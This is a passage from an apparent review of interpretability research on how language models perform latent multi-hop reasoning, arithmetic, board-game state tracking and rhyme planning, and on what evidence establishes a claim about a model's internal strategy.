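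Newer models do better on questions like these. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time, and chose subjects and answers with little connection between them.

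| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. Each score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so part of the improvement may come from knowing more facts. When Greenblatt switched to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling obscure award winners.

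Missing knowledge can't explain all the failures, though. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question. Without these filler tokens, the two-hop scores were 17% for Opus 4 and 46% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models must have already known the facts for most of the questions they answered correctly only with the filler.

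### Four causes of the same wrong answer

When a model gets the champagne question wrong, at least four explanations are possible:

1. The model never learned one of the facts.
2. It has stored the fact but can't produce it from the question.
3. It works out the bridge entity, but too late in its layers to use it.
4. It knows both facts and finds the bridge in time, but has never learned to combine them.

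The failure gives no evidence about the model's strategy in the first case, and very little in the second. In the third case, the model may be attempting the two-step route. The procedure itself fails only in the fourth case, and perhaps only for some facts.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, call this ambiguity knowledge-state aliasing. They used further training to try to repair gaps in models' knowledge. The models scored 5.17 points higher when the researchers chose the type of training by the state of the model's knowledge as well as by what it got wrong. A failure could also persist while its cause changed. Of the items a model still couldn't apply after a round of training, 57.1% showed a different pattern of recognition and recall than before.

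### Facts a model has stored but doesn't produce

To test for the second explanation, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers:

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The score, K, depends on how the researchers rank the answers. They can use an external measure, such as the probability the model assigns to each answer, or a probe trained on the model's hidden representations. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than every external measure, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

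One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave the right answer the higher probability in three of those pairs, and the probe scored it higher in all eight.

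Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best outward measure's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model that repeatedly fails to give an answer may therefore still have the fact.

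But knowledge of this kind may be useless for a two-hop question. The probe reads a hidden representation that the model forms after reading both the question and a proposed answer. The model may recognise that "Volvo Buses" fits when it is given that answer, yet be unable to produce it from the question alone. The champagne question doesn't mention France, so a fact that the model can only recognise may help it no more than a fact it never learned.

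Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much stronger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it after reading the original text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, they asked at which club Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%.

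Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model that answered each question correctly for 93% of facts, with independent errors, would pass all four for only 0.93⁴ = 75%. But the errors weren't independent. Models had particular trouble with the reverse questions, although they recognised the answers just as well in multiple-choice form.

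Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only from inside a model. They also found that written reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. So if a model may reason in writing during a knowledge check but must answer the two-hop question immediately, it can pass the check with facts it can't retrieve when answering the question.

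### Facts retrieved too late

The third explanation comes from an older study of six Llama and Pythia models, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). A typical question asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where John Lennon is the bridge and Yoko Ono is the answer. To study failures that missing facts couldn't explain, the researchers selected two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it answered both single-fact questions correctly. They also excluded questions that the model could answer with either the song or the word "performer" left out.

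Using Patchscopes, the researchers could read the bridge entity at the end of the phrase describing it in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. So the bridge often appeared even when the model answered wrongly. The researchers proposed that some of these failures happen because the bridge appears too late. Different layers may store different facts, and if John Lennon emerges only after the layers that could supply Yoko Ono, the model can't complete the second step.

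The timing gives this idea mixed support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. It also appeared later for wrong answers in three other models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the remaining two.

Back-patching was the more direct test. The researchers saved a hidden representation from a later layer, reran the same question, and inserted the saved representation at an earlier layer so that the model could process it again. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token position.

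That criterion is generous, because a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer to try. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one pair would succeed on 39% of questions. Real pairs aren't independent, and in Llama 2 13B the successes clustered in particular layers, which suggests they weren't purely accidental. But a useful baseline would be how often at least one back-patch produces a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as another musician's spouse. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use.

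Retrieval that comes too late also probably doesn't fully explain failures in newer models. Filler tokens nearly doubled Opus 4's score on Greenblatt's two-hop questions without giving the model more layers. The extra positions may help a model find the bridge at an earlier layer, but they can't send a late result back through the early layers as back-patching does, because attention can't carry information from a later layer to an earlier one.

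### Facts a model never learned to combine

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives the clearest case of the fourth explanation. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in the two-hop training questions.

After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. The model could also learn to use a first fact that had appeared only on its own, although this took longer.

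The researchers traced the difference to the upper layers. By layer 5, the logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers have already retrieved the answer by then, and the upper layers only pass it to the output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to retrieve the second fact, and they had learned to do this only for the facts they were trained to retrieve.

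Two remedies support this account. The researchers further trained only the upper layers, using single facts presented as hidden representations and no two-hop questions. This substantially improved accuracy on the combinations that had failed. They also trained a looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, so that the second look-up uses the same weights as the first. It reached 97% on questions where only the second fact had never been combined with another in training, and 84% where neither fact had. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

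The ordinary model therefore used a two-step procedure for most of its facts, but not for others that it could state correctly when asked directly. Researchers who tested only the second group would have found correct answers to the direct questions and a readable bridge, but wrong answers to the two-step questions. They might have concluded that the model had no two-step procedure.

Experiments on larger models fit the pattern seen in the small model trained on random symbols, which may be a poor guide to commercial models. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts taught to them through further training, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. A plausible reason is that the real fact had already appeared in many contexts during the original training, some of which required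 the model to use it in a longer inference.

A comparison by Greenblatt shows that one additional step can greatly reduce even a strong model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right sum of two recalled numbers, such as two people's ages at death, 85.7% of the time. When the question asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3%. Both kinds of question drew on nearly the same pool of facts, and Opus 4.5 can surely name an element from its atomic number, so it must usually have failed to use a sum it could have stated if asked.

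### Missing information or later interference

Counting the letters in a word needs no knowledge of the world, but models may still lack information about spelling, because they process tokens rather than letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether missing spelling information explains why models count letters badly. They studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is".

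The right answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama base models gave each answer about equally often. Yet linear probes at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the right count and that components in the last layers then suppress it.

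The probes show that the models have usable information about spelling, so missing information is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the models compute the count. The word "apple" may activate separate features for a p in second place and a p in third place, and a linear probe trained on counts can add them up itself. The researchers used no control tasks because no word appeared in both the training and test sets. This stops the probe from memorising words, but not from learning to add. It would be better to test whether the probe can also find the number of p's when the prompt asks about another letter. If it did equally well, it would be relying on the word's spelling rather than an answer the model had worked out.

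The evidence for late suppression has a similar weakness. Datta and colleagues measured it with the logit lens as

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer)

and applied it only to prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts the gap must be positive at the last layer, because the model chose the wrong answer. It will usually be near zero in early layers, where the lens gives little probability to any number. A rise towards the end is therefore guaranteed, even if the right answer never had any support to lose. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, 1, by about 30 percentage points. This could be a simple bias towards 1 that makes the model wrong whenever the count is 2 or 3.

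Activation patching gives somewhat better evidence. Restoring one attention head in Qwen's last layer to its ordinary activity made the right answer less likely, which suggests that the head suppresses it. But the test used only prompts on which the model already favoured the right count, so it doesn't show that the head causes the errors. Disabling the suspected components on the failed prompts would be more informative. If the right count is present but suppressed, accuracy should rise well above 33%, both for words that contain the letter once and for words that contain it two or three times.

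Another possible explanation is that some of the information doesn't reach the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, their probes were less accurate there than at the end of the word.

### How far to trust a knowledge check

A knowledge check reduces these problems but misclassifies some questions. Suppose we apply one to the two models that have the facts for 60% and 30% of the questions. It would pass 95% of the questions whose facts a model has and fail the other 5% because they are phrased awkwardly. It would also pass 20% of the questions whose facts the model lacks, because the model guesses correctly.

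| | Model that knows 60% | Model that knows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that pass the check | 65% | 42.5% |
| Share of these whose facts the model really knows | 88% | 67% |
| Bridge readable among the questions that pass | 71% | 57% |

The true figure for known facts is 80% in both models. The check narrows the measured gap between them from 21 points to 14. A gap remains because lucky guesses make up a larger share of the less knowledgeable model's passes.

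Asking about each fact in several wordings removes many random guesses, but it also rejects more facts that the model knows. It removes few guesses based on names, because a model that guesses Sweden from "Lindgren" will probably do so in every wording. Saynova and colleagues therefore needed separate filters for names and for obscure subjects.

Checking only that the model knows the facts can increase the share of questions that have a shortcut. Models tend to know famous facts, whose subjects and answers are the most likely to occur together in text. SOCRATES also removes the shortcuts, which leaves an unusual set of questions where the model knows both facts but the subject and answer rarely or never appear together. The 80% success rate for countries applies to those questions. It doesn't show how the same models answer the champagne question, where a direct association is likely, or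 how they would handle obscure facts once they learned them.

Researchers don't have to check whether the model knows the facts if they put them in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, all without written reasoning, so it can chain several look-ups internally. By contrast, most of the small models in Allen-Zhu's birth-year experiment did little better than guessing. However, finding an entry in a table is a different task from recalling a fact learned in training, and Opus 4.5 may be able to do the first in cases where it can't do the second.

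### When the probe supplies the missing fact

A probe can also learn from its training labels which products go with which countries. If a researcher trains and tests a probe on the same 100 cheeses, it might score 100% even though the model never learned where any of them comes from. The researcher would then wrongly report that the model represents the country but fails to use it.

Gekhman and colleagues took two precautions against this. They made sure the probe's training examples gave no information about the facts in the test. They also trained it mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, an approach they call knowledge-aware probing. If the model has the relevant fact, its hidden representations probably contain some sign of which answers are right, which the probe can learn to detect. If the model lacks the fact, the probe can only fit the labels in some other way.

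A probe can still learn patterns that carry over to new facts, for instance that cheeses with French-looking names come from France. The questions that fail the knowledge check provide a comparison. If the probe finds the bridge on 80% of the known questions and 10% of the others, most of its success depends on what the model knows. If it finds the bridge on 80% of both, either the probe is relying on patterns it learned or the model has hidden knowledge. Invented cheeses with randomly assigned countries would help to tell these explanations apart, since the model can't have hidden knowledge about them.

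The choice of training labels can also affect what a probe seems to reveal about why a model failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models that reason in writing. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some attempts, the problem was beyond the model from the start. In others, success stayed possible throughout, or one step ruined an attempt that had been going well.

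They then compared two probes on the same layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The first, trained on whether final answers were right, scored a ruined attempt above a recoverable one 76% of the time. The second, trained on how often restarted attempts succeeded, did so only 40% of the time. The probes' training differed in other ways too, so the labels may not be the only reason for the gap. But a researcher who had only one of the probes could easily have mistaken its ranking for the model's internal estimate of its chances of success.

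## How have claims about strategies fared in arithmetic, board games and verse?

Anyone can guess the two-step strategy from a two-hop question, but in other tasks researchers have had to look inside a network, propose a strategy from what they found, and test it. The five claims give a way to compare the results: decodable information (claim 1), an edit that changes the output (claim 2), the role of the named variable (claim 3), a procedure that accounts for the behaviour (claim 4), and a stated range of inputs (claim 5).

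### Addition on a clock

The most complete account of a learned strategy concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out an algorithm from its weights.

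The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle:

10 → (0.50, −0.87)

3 → (0, 1)

It then adds the angles with two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87. To widen this gap, the network repeats the calculation on circles with other step sizes and adds the scores. With steps of 150°, the neighbours score −0.87, which cancels their first score. The right answer now totals 2, and the next-highest total is 1.

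The trained network used five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from its outputs except these circles' waves, its error fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the network perform much worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas that the algorithm predicts, and accuracy didn't change. The task has only 12,769 possible questions, so they could check their account on essentially all of them.

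The strategy was also visible inside the network before it affected the answers to new questions. The network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on new questions stayed low for roughly 10,000 passes through the data. But the circular procedure had been developing since about pass 1,400.

### A rival that uses the same circles

This looked like claims 4 and 5, but in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can learn something else. They named the algorithm described above "the Clock". A transformer they trained with its attention fixed to treat all positions equally also placed numbers on circles, but its outputs didn't fit the Clock.

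The network's algorithm is called the Pizza. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easier for a feed-forward block to compute than the multiplication of inputs that the Clock requires.

The Pizza has a weakness that makes it possible to tell the two apart. The numbers 10 and 4 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 12. On any one circle, the Pizza's score for the right answer therefore shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides:

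Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network's width and attention strength influenced which algorithm it learned. A probe for the circles would have succeeded on networks using either algorithm, so it could not have distinguished between them.

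Later work has disputed the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined all the neurons for each circle together. Both networks had the filled disc that averaging produces, and the researchers conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one abstract algorithm. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate common to all the groups. This is roughly like finding the number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when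 divided by 13, which is 10.

In all these accounts, the networks represent numbers as points on several circles and add up scores that peak at the right answer. This shared description supports claims 4 and 5. The accounts differ on how a network gets from two points on a circle to their sum, so even in a one-layer network, whether claim 4 holds depends on how detailed the proposed procedure is.

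Researchers can also miss a procedure if they analyze a network with an unsuitable transform. Under the usual Fourier transform, networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a transform suited to multiplication and found a few clean frequencies. The networks were turning multiplication into addition with a form of logarithm.

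### Rules, helices and parallel paths

Language models learn arithmetic as part of their training on ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do it with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later feed-forward blocks were enough to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No such neuron can identify the answer alone, but several together can. If a second neuron favoured results between 155 and 165, and a third favoured results ending in 8, only 158 would fit all three.

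An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Disabling all the neurons of one type cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because a neuron that is inactive on a prompt can't affect the answer. But the result shows that the neurons matter on the prompts expected from their patterns, which supports claim 2 and, to some extent, claim 3.

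The account explains the models' mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues found that the prompts Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. They had expected that too few rules might apply to the prompts it got wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. These are the positions for 36 + 59 = 95:

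| Number | Line | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 59 | 59 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| 95 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Each entry in the last row is the sum of the two above it, wrapped around where necessary. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers this way, using a form of the Clock.

To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right total by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for inserting the whole hidden representation. A standard compression with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.1, and a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. This is good evidence for claim 3 as it applies to the inputs to addition. Its range is limited, because the compression did better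 than the helix on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation.

The evidence for the Clock itself is weaker. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two helices to the last token, feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate how the model builds this helix. Patching it in restores the right answer, but this would happen however the model had added the numbers, because the helix for a sum of 95, for example, already contains the answer. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. The evidence therefore does not establish claim 4.

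*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, followed the connections between features, and checked important steps by intervening on the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, only 95 fits both.

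When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in the trace. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add, so its description is not evidence that it used a carrying strategy.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

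*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but much of their disagreement is about how to describe what the model does. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account, a reading of the circle of 10 in another, and part of the last-digit path in Anthropic's. The line and the circle of 100 could similarly supply the approximate path or the rules about ranges.

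The accounts differ about how the computation is organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, in which about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe stages, in which later layers use a representation of the sum. If that representation is general, it should also be useful for tasks other than answering sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a result of this kind, in which Llama 3.1 8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. That is hard to reconcile with a separate set of rules for each kind of question, though the shared mechanism could itself consist of many rules. To distinguish the accounts further, a researcher could ask the model whether 36 + 59 is more than 90, replace the helix for 95 with the one for 85, and see whether the answer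 changes to no.

None of the three accounts describes language models carrying digits the way schools teach it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers edited the units circuit so that the new digits should produce a carry, then checked whether the tens digit also went up by one. The results suggested that some other mechanism handles carries. However, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of the carry in a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a space before each output digit where the network could store it. According to the paper, this doesn't contradict the results on large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

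### 21, then 42, then 49

A longer calculation has intermediate results that researchers can look for with a lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model answered correctly. Neither the intermediate results, 21 and 42, nor the answer, 49, appeared in the first third of the network. All three then rose through the rankings together until about 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reached first place. The value 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 came first only in the final layers.

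The order fits a step-by-step calculation, but on its own it supports only claim 1. The researchers therefore used activation patching, which showed that each value mattered to the calculation at about the depths where the lens had detected it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda gives particular weight to a version of this check that did not use the lens and instead represented the values by average differences between activations. The same bands of layers appeared, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens. Nanda adds that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

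This evidence supports claim 2 and, for expressions of this form, comes close to supporting claim 3. It also supports one part of claim 4, the order of the steps, but doesn't show how the model performs each step. Under any of the three accounts of addition (rules, a helix or two parallel paths), Opus could add 4 and 17 and still produce 21 before 42.

The arithmetic result is among those Nanda's team could not replicate on Qwen 3.6 27B, though they tested new questions and not this calculation. Tokenization may be part of the reason, since the lens can miss a number that a model splits into digits, and swapping number words worked poorly even in Claude. So the ordered calculation is well supported in one model, on one kind of expression, and it is too early to assume that other models work the same way.

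### A board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move flips every straight run of the opponent's discs that lies between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when the researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, so it can't simply have memorised games.

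Small neural-network probes could read the board from the model's hidden representations. They got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% for probes of an untrained network. The researchers then edited the representations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, and let the model continue. Its predictions closely matched the legal moves on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model had no examples of them to recall.

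This is some of the clearest evidence for claim 3 in any network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that simply adding a direction for "mine" or "yours" worked about as well as a search guided by a flexible probe. That makes it much less likely that the search found an unusual route to the right predictions, as it could have.

The edits show that the model uses the board to choose legal moves, but not how it keeps the board up to date. It might have learned the general rule, which is to follow each direction from the new disc across the opponent's discs and flip them if the run ends in one of your own. Or it might have learned many local rules, such as "if the move was C3, D3 is theirs and E3 is mine, flip D3". There are 960 such rules, counting every playable square, direction and length of run. A network that had learned them all would never make a mistake, and this model has about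 16,000 feed-forward neurons in which to store them.

A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, reported that many of the model's neurons behave like local rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that such rules are enough for Othello's legal moves, whereas in arithmetic no heuristic is likely to cover every result. Whether the model updates the board with a general rule or a set of local ones, it would produce the same readable board and respond to the same edits. A better test would be to leave one pattern out of training, such as runs of five discs along the top edge, and see whether the model flips them correctly. A general rule should transfer to the missing pattern, but a set of local rules probably would not.

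### Testing what a model generalises from

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried another way to look for a general model of the world, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a model a little further on a new task whose answers depend only on the true state, such as the Othello board, and see how it generalises. Their inductive-bias test has two parts:

respect for state = share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction

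separation of states = share of different-state pairs that get different predictions

Two games can reach the same board through the same moves in a different order. If a model generalises from the board, it should treat these games alike in any new task that depends on the board.

The Othello models did poorly by this standard. They tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The test gave a similar result for planetary orbits. A transformer predicted the paths of planets accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best described the predicted forces changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

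These results are compatible with the successful edits because the two methods test different things. The edits show that the model uses a board when it predicts moves, while the inductive-bias test shows what it relies on when it learns something new. Further training can favour whichever features adapt fastest, and the original training rewarded legal next moves. The test therefore doesn't overturn claim 3 for legal moves, but it is evidence against extending that claim to "the model understands the board" and uses it for any task that involves Othello.

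### Looking ahead in chess

A model can choose a legal move in Othello by knowing only the present board, but playing chess well usually requires some idea of what will happen next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead internally or just recognises good moves by their patterns. The engine normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the network also plays well without the search.

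The network keeps a separate hidden representation for each of the 64 squares. The researchers took puzzles with a clear winning line, changed each position slightly to spoil the solution, and patched the representations of single squares from the changed position into the original. Patching the square where the player's piece would land after the opponent's reply often had an unusually large effect on the choice of the immediate move. One attention head carried information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move, and blocking that connection did more harm than blocking all the head's other connections. A probe could also predict the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

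This is strong evidence for claims 1 and 2, and the attention head gives some support to claim 3. But a network could recognise a familiar mating pattern in which a particular square matters without working through the moves that lead there. To establish claim 3, a researcher would replace the expected later move with a different one and check that the network then chose the first move that prepares for the new one. The puzzles were also selected for having a clear line that the network could solve, so the result is weak evidence about quiet positions with many reasonable moves.

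Follow-up work has extended and complicated the finding. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that the network considers more than one line. How far and how clearly it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to the same engine. Later layers generally played better, but the network sometimes found the right move early and then dropped it before the output, which doesn't look like a simple search that keeps the best line found so far. The network probably does represent future moves, but the procedure that uses them is still unknown, so claim 4 remains open.

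### Choosing the rhyme first

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse, rather than improvising until the end of the line and then looking for a rhyme. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

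When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word about 70% of the time. The edit worked only at the line break, which is hard to explain if it merely made the model more likely to say the word. This supports claim 3, because the word acts as a plan for the end of the line. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the others, or the model may sometimes write without planning, so the evidence doesn't show that it always writes verse this way.

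The Jacobian lens showed a similar plan in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the rhyme itself. The researchers applied the swap at every position, including the last, where it could have produced "light" directly without any plan. "Morning" comes earlier, and Nanda takes the change as a sign that the model works out which word would lead naturally to the planned ending. But "morning" and "light" often occur together, so pushing the model towards "light" may simply make "morning" more likely too. Making the swap only at the line break, as in the 2025 experiments, would be a better test.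 The example supports claim 2 and is consistent with claim 3.

Nanda's team also failed to replicate the poetry result on Qwen 3.6 27B. At the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", the lens showed Chinese tokens for "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". When the team steered against such tokens, the model sometimes stopped rhyming, though the team picked the published examples by hand. In the review, Nanda treats this as preliminary evidence that the tokens help Qwen work out what kind of text it is reading. If so, Qwen may be using the line break to recognise a poem, while Claude has already begun to plan the next line. But the replication could also have missed a plan that Qwen stores elsewhere or can't express in a single token. To find out, researchers would first need to check that Qwen can reliably complete the couplets, then look for the rhyme with a probe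 as well as the lens.

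## What evidence should a claim about a model's strategy have to meet?

Several of these accounts of arithmetic and board games passed their original tests but still needed revision. For example, the Clock formula fitted its network's outputs very well, but later researchers concluded that networks don't compute it in the form first described. A good test score is therefore not enough to establish a model's strategy. Researchers have proposed several further standards that catch different mistakes.

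### Three scores for a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, such as attention heads, that researchers believe performs a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes the sentences about Mary and John, introduced three tests for circuits. Let F be the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, M the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, the researchers knocked out every component outside it.

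A circuit C is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model M, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance. In GPT-2, F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) differed from it by 0.46, or 13%.

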